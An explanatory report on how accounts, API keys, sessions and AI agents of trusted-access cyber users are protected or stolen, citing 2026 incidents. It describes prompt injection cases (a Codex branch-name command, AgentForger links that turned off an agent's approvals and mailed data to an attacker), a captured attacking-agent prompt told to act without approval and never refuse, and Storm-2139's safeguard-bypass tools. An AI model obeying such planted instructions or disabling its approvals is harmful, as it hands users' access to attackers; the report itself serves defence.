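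Passkeys would not have helped Clorox if the help-desk agent had been equally willing to replace them. The agent's job is to get people working again, and most callers who say they are locked out are telling the truth. Many trusted users depend on similar help desks. When an organisation runs its own login system, an employee who loses a key generally goes to the employer for help, so the AI company's recovery rules don't apply.

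### OpenAI's recovery rules for individuals

OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, which individual trusted users must turn on, removes account recovery by email and text message. Users who are locked out can regain access only with a backup passkey, a security key or a recovery key, which is a secret they saved for emergencies.

If Mara, the freelance researcher in the invented case, lost every sign-in method, she would have to enter a recovery key and then wait 48 hours before completing the recovery. OpenAI says its support staff can explain these options but can't bypass or remove the setting, reset a password, or add or remove sign-in methods. An attacker who deceives support staff should therefore not be able to get into the account through them.

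The 48-hour wait protects against someone who has stolen a recovery key. If Mara still has her passkeys, she has two days to sign in and stop the thief, provided OpenAI warns her that a recovery has begun. The same delay applies if she really has lost everything. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days, so a defender locked out at the start would have missed a large part of it. Keeping a spare hardware key in another building avoids the wait.

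Where Mara keeps the recovery key also matters. If she emails it to herself, anyone who gets into her email can use it to recover her account after the two-day delay. If she leaves it in a file on her laptop, malware can copy it. A paper copy in a locked drawer is safer from remote attackers, though she could lose it in a fire.

A user who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently. If the losses are independent and each method has the same yearly chance q of being lost, the chance of losing all k methods is:

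chance of permanent lockout = q^k

With an invented q of 5%, someone with two methods has a 0.25% chance of lockout each year, and someone with three has a 0.0125% chance. Among 2,000 users, that is about five lockouts a year with two methods, or one every four years with three. The risk is higher than these figures for anyone who carries both keys and the laptop in one bag, since all of them can be stolen at once.

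This trade-off seems reasonable for a trusted user. If Mara is locked out, she loses her saved conversations and, for some weeks, her access with reduced safeguards, but she can presumably open a new account and apply again. If an intruder takes over her account and reads about her client's unpatched flaws, she can't undo that. For someone who keeps years of personal writing in ChatGPT and has no particular enemies, permanent lockout may well be the greater danger, which is a good reason for OpenAI to keep the setting optional for the public.

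NIST's guidelines also allow users to recover an account by proving their identity again. Individual trusted users have already shown Persona an identity document, so OpenAI could compare a new selfie with the earlier record. This would help honest users who have lost every other way to log in. It would also let a criminal with a good deepfake into any account, whereas under the current rules a deepfake can't get anyone into an account that has already been approved.

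A new identity check would make more sense as an addition to the recovery key. OpenAI already requires a new check from users who lose trusted access by turning off Advanced Account Security. But starting a recovery doesn't by itself remove trusted access if the account still meets the security requirements, so someone who recovers Mara's account with a stolen key may also get her reduced safeguards. OpenAI could restore the account after 48 hours but withhold trusted access until she repeats the identity check. She would get her conversations back as soon as she does now, and a thief would also have to pass the check to get trusted access.

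### Why the site doesn't ask for the key again

Recovery rules don't affect an attacker who arrives after the owner has signed in. Asking Mara to touch her hardware key for every prompt would make the service unusable, so after sign-in the server relies on a session token in her browser. The browser usually stores the token in a cookie, a small piece of data that it sends back to the site with every request.

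Nothing in an ordinary token connects it to the key or to Mara's laptop, so it works just as well on a thief's computer.

Attackers usually steal session cookies with an infostealer, a type of malware that searches a computer for passwords, cookies and other valuable data. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, who work on Chrome at Google, explain in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that the malware can take cookies already in the browser or wait for the user to sign in to more accounts. It then sends the cookies to the attacker's server, and criminals bundle and sell them. According to Ackerman and colleagues, software alone can't reliably prevent the theft on any operating system, because malware with enough access can read the same files and memory as the browser.

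Attackers can also get session tokens from places other than the owner's computer. From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to files from 134 customers in the customer support system of Okta, a company that provides login services to other businesses. Some of the files were recordings of browser traffic that customers had uploaded to help Okta's staff diagnose problems, and some of these recordings contained live session tokens. The intruder used stolen tokens to hijack the sessions of five of those customers.

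One of the five was BeyondTrust, a security company. It says the intruder used an administrator's token within 30 minutes of the upload. An extra rule BeyondTrust had set for its administration website blocked the first attempt. But the rule didn't apply to Okta's programming interface, where the intruder used the same token to create a new account. BeyondTrust noticed and shut the account down. An extra check therefore has to cover every route to the same action.

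Most 2026 figures on stolen AI logins measure exposure to malware, not the number of accounts stolen. On 1 June The Hacker News reported that codexui-android, a working remote web interface for OpenAI's Codex, had for about a month sent users' Codex authentication tokens to an attacker each time they ran it. The tool had more than 29,000 downloads a week, or about 116,000 over four weeks. Those counts include repeat downloads and automated systems, so the number of people affected was probably much smaller. In May, a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool on Hugging Face reached 244,000 downloads while delivering an infostealer to Windows users. That figure doesn't measure how many people ran the malware or had an AI account.

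A more direct but dated count comes from the security company Group-IB, which reported in June 2023 that it had found saved ChatGPT logins in data from 101,134 infected devices over the previous year. Most of those logins would have been passwords, which no longer work on an account with Advanced Account Security. The Codex tool is a more worrying precedent for trusted users because it stole tokens, and its victims were developers who chose a program that worked as advertised.

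### Shorter sessions and repeated checks

The simplest defence is to make tokens expire sooner. A token stolen at a random moment in a fixed-length session will work for half the session's length on average, so a thief would get 15 days from a 30-day session and 6 hours from a 12-hour one. Advanced Account Security shortens sessions for this reason, though OpenAI didn't give the new length when it announced the setting.

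Many websites extend a session for as long as someone keeps using it, so a thief could keep a stolen session alive indefinitely. To prevent this, NIST sets two limits, one on inactivity and one on total session length. At AAL3, its strictest level, the user must sign in again at least every 12 hours, and NIST recommends ending the session after 15 idle minutes. At AAL2, it recommends a new sign-in at least every 24 hours and ending the session after one idle hour.

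Shorter sessions would have done little to protect Mara. The malware on her laptop could have copied a new token each morning, and the intruder had her files before even a 12-hour session would likely have ended.

Advanced Account Security also sends an alert after each login and lets users review their active sessions. The alerts help against someone who signs in with a stolen passkey, but not against a thief with a copied token, as in Mara's case. The session list may not help either, since it may show only the session she started herself.

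The provider can also ask for the hardware key again before particularly sensitive actions. A thief with Mara's token could then read her conversations but would need the key to register a new passkey, change the recovery settings or turn on reduced safeguards. The check would stop a thief who works from another computer, since the thief can't touch her key. Malware on her laptop might wait until she expects a prompt and get her to approve the wrong request, but this attack is harder to arrange and gives her a chance to notice.

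A provider can also repeat the check when something about the session changes. After its breach, Okta began making administrators sign in again if their session moved to a different network. This works well for office staff, but Mara's VPN changes her apparent network several times a day. She would have to either touch her key each time or ask for an exception, which would remove the protection.

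### Tying a session to one device

Device Bound Session Credentials, or DBSC, are meant to make a stolen cookie useless on another computer. Google designed the system with Microsoft as an open web standard. It works as follows:

1. When Mara signs in, Chrome creates a pair of linked keys. A security chip in her laptop protects the private key, and the website stores the public key with her session.
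2. The website gives her browser a cookie that expires soon.
3. When the browser needs a new cookie, the website asks it to prove that it still has the private key.
4. The browser uses the private key to sign the proof, and the website issues another short-lived cookie.

The keys resemble a passkey, but Mara doesn't have to touch anything because the browser renews the cookie in the background. Malware can still copy the cookie, but the thief can't renew it without the chip. If the cookie lasts ten minutes, for example, the copy will work for about five minutes on average.

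The system doesn't protect a session from malware that stays on the laptop. Such malware could send its requests through Mara's browser, and the chip would keep signing. But the attacker would have to work from her laptop, where antivirus software might detect the malware, and couldn't sell the session.

Google says session theft fell significantly on the accounts it protected with an early version of DBSC, but it gives no figure. Attackers may also have switched to unprotected accounts, which would make DBSC look more effective than it would be if every site used it.

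Chrome's support for DBSC grew over the first half of 2026. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* announced it to website developers with Chrome 145, and in April Google described its wider release with Chrome 146. Since 28 May, it has been on by default in Chrome on Windows for customers of Google Workspace, the company's business software, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). As of April, Google planned to add Mac support in a later version of Chrome and was considering software keys for computers without a suitable chip.

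Each website has to add DBSC to its own login system, so having the right browser isn't enough. OpenAI's announcement of Advanced Account Security lists shorter sessions but doesn't mention binding them to a device. DBSC is also designed for browser cookies. It would not have protected the Codex tokens that the malicious tool collected, because developers ran that tool outside the browser.

Organisations that use single sign-on, in which one account opens several services, have more than one session to protect. An employee might sign in to Google Workspace and use that account to open an AI service. DBSC can tie the Google session to the employee's laptop, but the AI service then starts its own session, which a thief could steal separately. Ackerman and colleagues were still developing a way to tie both sessions to the same key. This matters for trusted access because organisations hold the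 higher tiers and often use single sign-on.

### How researchers got into OpenAI employees' accounts

In July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron took over ChatGPT accounts without stealing anything from the owners' computers. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they combined a flaw in OpenAI's public help forum with a weakness in the company's login system. They reached the accounts of several OpenAI employees and, through one of those accounts, an internal code repository.

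| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | The researchers begin examining how the forum handles uploaded images |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | They gain control of the forum |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty programme |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | They enter employee accounts, prove their access to the repository and stop testing |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its part |
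| 28 July | Discourse, which makes the forum software, publishes a security advisory |
| 1 September | OpenAI pays a bounty of $6,500 |
| 13 September | Hacktron publishes its account |

The forum flaw was in an image library that Discourse used. The library's developers had fixed it the year before but hadn't marked the change as a security fix, so the forum's version never received it. Discourse had a patch ready within two days of Hacktron's report and also isolated its image processing from the rest of the server.

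The second weakness was in how OpenAI let people sign in to the help forum with their OpenAI accounts. In a sound design, OpenAI checks the user's passkey and then gives the forum a token that does little more than confirm who the user is. OffSeq's *AI-Built Exploit and Sign-In Flaw Opened Path to Internal OpenAI Code* (2026), an automated summary of a SecurityWeek report, says that the tokens carried excessive permissions. Whoever controlled the forum could use them to get into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in there.

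One OpenAI employee had connected Codex to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. The researchers used this connection to propose a harmless change to the repository, which proved their access without requiring them to read the code. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* that sources told the Wall Street Journal the repository contains OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". According to OffSeq's summary, OpenAI's review found that the researchers had limited read access to descriptions of private repositories and records of changes. The review didn't confirm any access to Slack messages, which the accounts could also have exposed.

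OpenAI fixed its flaw about 14 hours after the researchers reported it, by narrowing the tokens' permissions and cancelling the affected tokens and sessions. That is fast, but criminals would not have reported the flaw and could have kept their access until someone noticed them. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, relays Hacktron's statement that, of the many companies where it tested image processing, only Shopify noticed anything.

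The affected users had done nothing wrong. They had only used OpenAI's own sign-in button on OpenAI's own forum. Their sign-in method probably made no difference, since the forum received its token after they had passed OpenAI's check. By 19 September OpenAI had not publicly described the login flaw, according to The Hacker News, so outsiders can't tell how long it existed or whether Advanced Account Security limited it.

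No published report mentions the researchers entering a trusted user's account. But some trusted users do have accounts on that forum, where the Daybreak Blue users who lost their access in August went to complain. If any of them had signed in before the fix, the flaw could have exposed their accounts, whatever kind of key they owned.

### What the user's own controls leave out

A small change to the earlier model shows why better keys can't make up for a weak provider. Let p be the yearly chance that an attacker gets into an account through its owner, and g the chance that an attacker exploits a flaw at the provider that exposes every account. If the two are independent, then:

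yearly chance of compromise for one account = g + (1 − g) × p

Suppose a hardware key has reduced p to 0.01% and g is 0.1%, both invented numbers. The total is about 0.11%, and even a key that reduced p to zero would leave 0.1%. An attacker who goes through the provider might also get all 2,000 accounts at once, rather than only Mara's.

AI may be making g larger. Hacktron's researchers found the image flaw with Claude Opus 4.8, but that model could not build a reliable exploit for the forum's standard setup. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the researchers had a working exploit overnight (Bradbury, 2026, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*). Trent says the whole campaign, which covered many companies besides OpenAI, cost under $3,000 in model usage. He stresses that people chose the target and found the login flaw. Defenders can run the same searches on their own systems, but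 they have to install a fix on every server because an attacker needs only one that missed it.

Trent argues that OpenAI should separate forum logins from the accounts people use for its products, because any other service with the same sign-in connection would have given an attacker the same access. Separate logins would have limited the damage even with the permissions set wrongly. But users would have another account to protect, and many would probably reuse a password for it. Tokens with narrow permissions offer similar protection without the extra account, as long as OpenAI gives each connected service only the permissions it needs. The case for separation is stronger for employees and trusted users, who have more to lose and could use a different account on the forum.

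Trent criticised the $6,500 bounty as tiny compared with what a buyer might have paid for access to OpenAI's code. rootxharsh and colleagues published OpenAI's reply that its programme excluded testing of the forum and that the award was for the login flaw alone. Excluding the forum makes some sense because another company hosts it and hadn't agreed to OpenAI's rules. But a researcher who respected that limit might not have discovered how much an attacker could reach through a compromised forum. Hacktron had reasons besides the bounty to report the flaw, since it sells security tools and benefits from the publicity.

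Researchers reported other flaws in OpenAI's products in 2026. In March, Phantom Labs disclosed a flaw in Codex that could have exposed the tokens it uses to access GitHub, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). In July, Zenity Labs described a flaw that OpenAI had fixed by 8 June. An employee who clicked a link while signed in to ChatGPT could unknowingly create an AI agent that had the employee's access but was controlled by the attacker. The attacker didn't need to steal a token because the employee's browser sent the request with a valid one.

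Malware can also enter OpenAI through its employees' devices. In May, malicious code in TanStack, a widely used software library, reached two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data.

Trusted users can't inspect the provider's login system or its employees' devices. But they can limit the damage from a flaw at the provider, or from a thief on their own laptop, by keeping less in the account and connecting fewer tools to it.

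## API keys, cloud accounts and AI agents that act for a user

Passkeys and recovery rules protect an account when a person signs in. But a security team may want a model to check new code every night, when nobody is there to touch a hardware key. The program that runs these checks needs its own credential, and the simplest kind is an API key.

### Why an API key bypasses the sign-in

A developer signs in to the AI company's website, creates an API key, which is a long string of characters, and copies it into a program. The program sends the key with every request, and the server checks that the key is still valid before answering. The server can't request a passkey or a selfie, because there may be no person present to provide one. Anyone who copies the key therefore gets the same access as the program, even if the developer passed a document check and signed in with a hardware security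 key.

API keys are also easier to steal than passkeys. A hardware key never releases its private key, but a program has to read its API key, so the API key is stored in a configuration file, in a build server's settings or on a developer's laptop. Developers sometimes accidentally publish API keys with their code. Anthropic's *Authentication* warns against putting an API key in a web page, because every visitor can read it.

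Anthropic's older workspace keys belong to a workspace, which is a compartment of an organisation's account, so they keep working after the employee who created them leaves. The company now recommends keys that belong to a person or to a service account, which is an identity for a program. These keys stop working when an administrator removes that person or service account.

If the man who hijacked Mara's session had also created an API key, ending her sessions would have locked him out of the website but might have left the key working. Anyone cleaning up a compromised account should also check its list of API keys.

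### The trade in stolen model access

Security companies use the term "LLMjacking" for the theft of someone else's paid access to an AI model. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*, the security company Sysdig first identified it in May 2024. Some thieves use the access themselves, and others resell it.

*Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a case on 4 September in which thieves had a leaked administrator key for an account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and so did not need a key to a model. According to Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking*, FortiGuard Labs investigated and found that the thieves used the administrator key to create a new identity in the account, subscribe it to AI models on Amazon's marketplace and start running them. Deleting the leaked key would not necessarily have removed the new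 identity.

Thieves find leaked keys quickly. For Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, researchers leaked AWS keys on purpose. The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes in the fastest case. In November 2025, Sysdig observed an intruder using a language model go from leaked credentials to full control of an AWS account in 8 minutes.

Symantec, another security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026). Most came from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen API keys or searching for exposed configuration files. These were requests, not successful thefts, and one automated scanner can send thousands.

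In the summer of 2026 the decoy also captured the full instructions for an attacking agent. Its operators had sent them to what they thought was a working model that would plan and run the attack. The instructions told the model to look for new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. They also described reading other people's API keys as ordinary development work that the model should never refuse. If the agent had worked as intended, each break-in could have supplied keys to more models.

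The operators needed no key for the decoy because it appeared to accept requests from anyone. Some real servers are left open in the same way. Sysdig described an attacker who ran a hacking tool on someone else's Ollama server. Ollama is a program for hosting open-weight models, and it doesn't require credentials by default. Such a server has no provider that could notice the misuse or ban the user.

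An earlier court case shows more about how the resale business works. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a US federal court in Virginia, and in February 2025 it named four of them, based in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that the group, which it calls Storm-2139, collected customers' credentials that had leaked onto public websites and used them to access AI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Some members built tools to get around the models' safeguards, and others supplied access to users, who generated harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities.

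None of these reports mentions a stolen key that carried trusted access. But Storm-2139 had to build its own tools to get past the safeguards, and a trusted user's key would come with some of the cyber safeguards already relaxed. A group that sells access could presumably charge more for access through such a key.

### How long a stolen key works

Like a stolen session token, a key copied at a random moment has half its lifetime left on average, which is 3.5 days for a seven-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour credential. A key with no expiry date works until someone notices the theft and disables the key.

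The owner of an expiring key may also notice before it runs out. If the key lasts for a time L and the owner disables it a time d after the theft, and d is no longer than L, then:

thief's average access = d − d²/(2L)

If the owner takes longer than L to notice, the average is L/2. The table compares an owner who notices after 2 days with one who notices after 21 days, about as long as one group in Anthropic's cases kept using a stolen key.

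| Credential | Average access if the owner notices after 2 days | Average access if the owner notices after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts one hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Lasts 7 days | 1.7 days | 3.5 days |
| Lasts 30 days | 1.9 days | 13.7 days |
| Never expires | 2 days | 21 days |

If an organisation spots thefts within two days, a key that expires after seven days shortens a thief's access by only about seven hours compared with a key that never expires. The limit helps much more if nobody is monitoring for thefts. Either way, a thief who starts within minutes can do a lot of damage in a day or two.

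A one-hour credential can also expire before a thief uses it. Suppose someone accidentally publishes one at a random moment in its lifetime and the first thief tries it 17 minutes later, the average in Entro's experiment. The chance that it still works is (60 − 17)/60, or about 72%. A ten-minute credential would always have expired by then.

These calculations assume that the thief steals one credential once. Malware that stays on the machine can copy each new key as it arrives, as it could copy Mara's new session tokens.

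### How workload identity federation works

Replacing a key by hand every hour is impractical. Workload identity federation automates the process. A program proves its identity to the AI company and receives a short-lived credential. Anthropic made this generally available on 17 June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

The method works because the platform that runs a program can already identify it. GitHub Actions, for example, runs automated jobs for software projects and tracks which project each job belongs to. It can issue a short signed message naming the project, and Anthropic checks the signature much as a website checks one from a passkey.

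An administrator first sets up three things at Anthropic. The first is a record of the platform whose signatures Anthropic should accept. The second is a service account for the program to act as. The third is a rule that connects them, such as "a job from our code-scanning project on GitHub may act as the service account *code-scanner*". According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the program then goes through these steps:

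1. It gets a signed statement of its identity from its own platform.
2. It sends the statement to Anthropic and names the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature and compares the details in the statement with the rule.
4. If they match, Anthropic returns a short-lived credential for the service account.
5. The program sends this credential with each request to the model.
6. Shortly before the credential expires, the program presents a new statement and gets a new credential.

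The administrator can set the credential's lifetime to anything from 60 seconds to 24 hours. The default is one hour, although Anthropic's setup wizard suggests ten minutes. A second limit stops the credential from lasting much longer than the statement behind it:

lifetime = the shorter of (the rule's limit) and (2 × the time left on the statement), but at least 60 seconds

For example, if the rule allows an hour and the statement has 10 minutes left, the credential lasts 20 minutes. Anthropic's software starts trying to renew it two minutes before it expires, so a brief network fault shouldn't stop the program.

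Federation also makes requests easier to trace. If five programs share one API key, an investigator may not be able to tell from the logs which one sent a suspicious request. If each program has its own service account, the investigator can tell them apart, and an administrator can cut off one program without stopping the other four.

### What a thief can still take

The short-lived credential works for whoever holds it, so a thief can copy it and use it until it expires.

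A thief could also copy the signed statement and exchange it before the real program does. By default, Anthropic accepts each statement only once if it carries a unique identifier, so the real program's attempt then fails and leaves an entry in the organisation's authentication history. This could alert the owner, but a busy team may ignore it because ordinary software produces the same entry when it retries a failed request. An administrator can turn off the single-use check for platforms that don't issue new statements often enough, but a thief can then reuse a copied statement until it expires.

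An intruder who controls the machine where the program runs can request new statements from the platform at any time without copying anything, and the platform will correctly confirm that the requests come from the approved machine. But he has to keep working from the victim's system, as with a session bound to one laptop.

Anthropic warns that federation is only as secure as the service that signs the statements. If an AWS key that never expires can obtain those statements, the organisation still has a permanent secret, and stealing it is nearly as useful to an attacker as stealing a Claude API key.

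The rules can be too loose. To save work, an administrator with many similar programs can write one rule that accepts every program whose name begins with a certain prefix. Anyone who can create a program with a matching name on that platform could then get a credential too.

If Anthropic's software finds both an API key and a federation setup, it uses the API key. A team can therefore finish setting up federation, see its program working and not realise that the program still depends on the old key. Anthropic tells organisations to remove the old key everywhere, confirm that the program still works without it and then delete the key.

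### What the companies require

Anthropic and OpenAI limit trusted users' keys in different ways.

| Access | Rule on API keys | Limit on where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access, until 15 December 2026 | Only keys that expire within seven days | Only in a workspace that meets the tier's requirements |
| Anthropic Defense Access, from 15 December 2026 | No API keys | The same |
| Anthropic Red Team and Specialized Access | API keys turned off, according to the setup instructions | The same |
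| OpenAI Daybreak Blue and Red | A key from an approved project other than the default one | Only in that project |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | The same, with separate approval for the model | Only from approved network addresses, by default |

Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that a workspace gets reduced safeguards only if it meets the requirements, and that an administrator can see which ones it fails. Because the software enforces these limits, this is stronger than self-attestation, in which an organisation only states that it has a control. Organisations that joined before the October changes may still have older keys, because Anthropic let them keep their access under their existing terms.

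Anthropic's help page gives conflicting instructions about API keys for the two higher tiers. Anthropic asks applicants to state that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but the setup instructions require them to turn API keys off. Both could apply if the statement covers the organisation's keys in general and the setting covers only the workspace with reduced safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't explain this. The detailed requirements for each tier are in a separate help article, *CVP Security Requirements*, which applicants should check before building anything that relies on a stored key.

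The seven-day rule is a reasonable stopgap, but it creates a lot of work. A team with 20 keys would have to make more than 1,000 replacements a year. If someone forgets one, the program that uses the key stops working until it gets a new one, because an expired key can't be reactivated. Federation is less work once it is running. It suits a company with cloud servers better than a freelancer who runs scripts on a laptop, because the laptop may have no platform to confirm its identity. For interactive work, Anthropic offers a sign-in command that gives developers access without a stored key.

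OpenAI's restriction to approved projects addresses the separate danger posed by a company's older keys. The company may have made dozens over the years for chatbots and experiments, and some may have leaked. None of those keys gains reduced safeguards when the company joins Daybreak, because an owner enables Daybreak one project at a time and can't enable it for the default project, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

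In OpenAI's main programming interface, a request must also include a setting that asks for Daybreak access, or the model applies its standard safeguards. This prevents accidents but wouldn't stop a thief, who can add the same setting. A thief may not have to write a program, because OpenAI lets people sign in to Codex with an API key and gives them whatever access the key's project has.

The onboarding guide tells organisations to keep these keys secure but sets no maximum lifetime, which makes OpenAI less strict than Anthropic on this point. A key for an approved project could work for years if nobody replaced it, whereas a freelancer with a Blue account has to buy a certified hardware security key.

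### Limiting a key to certain addresses

An address allowlist is a list of the network addresses from which a key may be used. The server rejects requests from any other address, so a thief in another country who has copied the key can't use it from his own computer, even if the key hasn't expired. Allowlists work well with short key lifetimes, which limit how long a stolen key works but don't restrict where it can be used.

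OpenAI requires an IP allowlist by default for GPT-6 Cyber, and Anthropic offers one as an option for ordinary API keys. An allowlist would probably have blocked most of the stolen keys that people tried on Symantec's decoy, because the requests came from tens of thousands of different addresses.

An allowlist doesn't stop an intruder who is inside the organisation's network, because the intruder's requests come from an approved address. It is also weaker if the organisation shares its address with strangers. Thousands of customers may use the same VPN server, for example, so an allowlist that includes it admits anyone who subscribes to that VPN. Mara would have this problem. She could rent a small server with its own address and send her requests through that, but then she would have to secure the server too.

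OpenAI's guide requires limits on the IP addresses that can use an API key only for GPT-6 Cyber. A Red organisation can also use GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced refusals, and that model completed the hardest simulated network in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. If the organisation sets no address limits of its own, someone with a stolen key could use that model from anywhere. Extending the requirement to every model under Red would inconvenience teams that work from changing locations, but they could send their requests through a fixed company address.

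### Trusted access through a cloud account

To use Anthropic's programme through a cloud service, an administrator runs a command in the organisation's cloud account to prove that the applicant controls it. An organisation can link up to ten AWS accounts or Google Cloud projects. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue and GPT-5.6 Cyber under Red through Amazon Bedrock, also after giving its own approval.

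This separate approval would have limited the thieves in FortiGuard's case. With an administrator key they could subscribe to ordinary models, but they couldn't have bought trusted access on the marketplace. The danger is greater if the stolen key belongs to a cloud account that the AI company has already approved. An intruder with administrator rights there could probably create a new identity and give it permission to use the approved model. The AI company's passkey rules wouldn't affect him because he wouldn't need to use its login page.

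Anthropic advises organisations with several access tiers to keep each in its own workspace, role or cloud account. A dedicated cloud account is particularly useful because an administrator key for the company's website would then give no access to the security team's models.

Getting rid of permanent cloud keys also makes stolen ones easier to spot. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* describes an alert that is triggered when someone uses a permanent key to list the available models and then uses one within 15 minutes. Legitimate programs rarely trigger it because most use short-lived credentials and are already set up to use a particular model, while a thief usually has to find out which models are available.

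### How an agent inherits its user's access

An AI agent is a program that uses a model, rather than fixed instructions, to decide what to do next. It acts through tools such as a code repository or an email account. Once the user connects these tools, the agent can use them without another sign-in. An attacker who can influence the agent may therefore get the user's access without stealing their password, session or key.

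An agent's access depends on whose connections it uses. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that an agent in ChatGPT can use the connections of the person running it. In Slack, a workplace chat service, it generally uses connections that its builder set up or that several people share, because Slack can't prompt each person to sign in. If the builder has access to a confidential folder, a colleague without access might be able to learn what's in it by asking the agent.

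Two flaws that OpenAI fixed in 2026 show how attackers could have abused such connections. The first affected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which copies a project's code into an isolated environment and uses a GitHub token that acts for the user. Phantom Labs found that Codex didn't properly check the name of the branch (the version of the code) it was about to work on. Someone who could name a branch could hide a command in its name, and Codex would run it while preparing the task. The command could then send the GitHub token to the attacker, as SiliconANGLE reported in March.

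The user did nothing unusual in this attack, and several people working on the same project could have had their tokens stolen through one malicious branch name. The tokens were already short-lived, but an automated attack can use a token within seconds. The harm would have depended mainly on what the token allowed, and some companies give Codex broad access to all their repositories. OpenAI fixed the check on branch names and reduced what the tokens could do and how long they lasted.

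The second flaw, which Zenity Labs named AgentForger, affected ChatGPT's workspace agents. These agents handle repeated office tasks, and an employee sets one up by describing the task in ordinary language. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1*, a link could contain such a description, and ChatGPT would act on it as soon as a signed-in employee opened the link.

In Zenity's test, the new agent connected to the email, calendar and chat services that the victim had already linked. The victim saw no permission request because they had already granted access for their own purposes. OpenAI normally makes an agent ask before it sends an email or changes anything, but the attacker used the description to tell ChatGPT to turn that off for the victim's email. The description also set the agent to run every five minutes, check the victim's inbox for new instructions and email the results to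 the attacker.

The attack worked only on people who could use workspace agents and had connected at least one service. OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after Zenity reported it. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions and that nobody had detected any abuse.

A hardware key would not have helped, because the victim had already signed in. Shorter sessions would probably have made little difference, since the agent ran on OpenAI's servers after the victim closed the page. Someone would have had to find and delete the agent to remove the intruder.

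Removing the instructions from the link deals with only one of the two weaknesses Zenity blamed. The other was that the text used to instruct the agent could also switch off the approvals meant to restrain it. OpenAI could require the user to change the approval setting by hand, perhaps with a touch of the hardware key. This would be a small burden because people rarely need to change it.

Trusted users face more of this risk than most because they work with material written by attackers. When Mara asks an agent to examine a suspicious program, the program's author may have hidden instructions for the agent in it, as in the AI Now Institute's demonstration. If she has reduced the agent's safeguards for the job, it may also be less likely to refuse instructions to attack something.

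She can make such an attack less useful by limiting what the agent can access. For work on a suspicious program, she might use an isolated machine with no client files, no connection to her email and a GitHub token that can only read one repository. Organisations can enforce similar limits on workspace agents. OpenAI lets administrators choose which actions each connected service allows and restrict the details of those actions. These limits still apply if the agent follows an attacker's instructions, as long as the agent can't change them.

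## Controls inside organisations and at their contractors

An organisation that restricts an agent's tools can still give trusted access to the wrong people. The AI company usually can't prevent this, because it vets the organisation and leaves administrators to choose the users. In April 2026 Anthropic had a similar problem with one of its own contractors.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos

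Members of a private group on the chat service Discord that gathers information about unreleased AI models reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported the access on 21 April, citing documents and a person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

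The demonstration leaves little doubt that the group had access, but accounts differ on how it got in. The Next Web reports that the group guessed the model's web address from the format Anthropic used for other models, with some help from an employee of an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the guess relied on information hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* does not mention a guess and says the group combined the contractor's credentials with the Mercor information. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the contractor's employee got in first and then gave others access.

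These may be partial descriptions of the same method. The group could have used the contractor's login to enter a system for outside vendors, then used the guessed address to request Mythos. If so, the guess worked only because that login had access to the model. A server should check that an account has permission to use a model even when the request has the right address, because people can guess an address or find it in leaked files.

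Anthropic confirmed much less than news outlets reported. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* gives the company's position, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the vendor system in more detail.

| Question | Confirmed by Anthropic | Reported by news outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders get access? | It was investigating a report that they had | Yes, with a live demonstration |
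| Where? | The report concerned one vendor's environment | A system reserved for Anthropic's outside vendors |
| For how long? | No dates given | From 7 April until at least 21 April |
| What did they do? | Nothing stated | Simple tasks such as building websites, and no cyberattacks |
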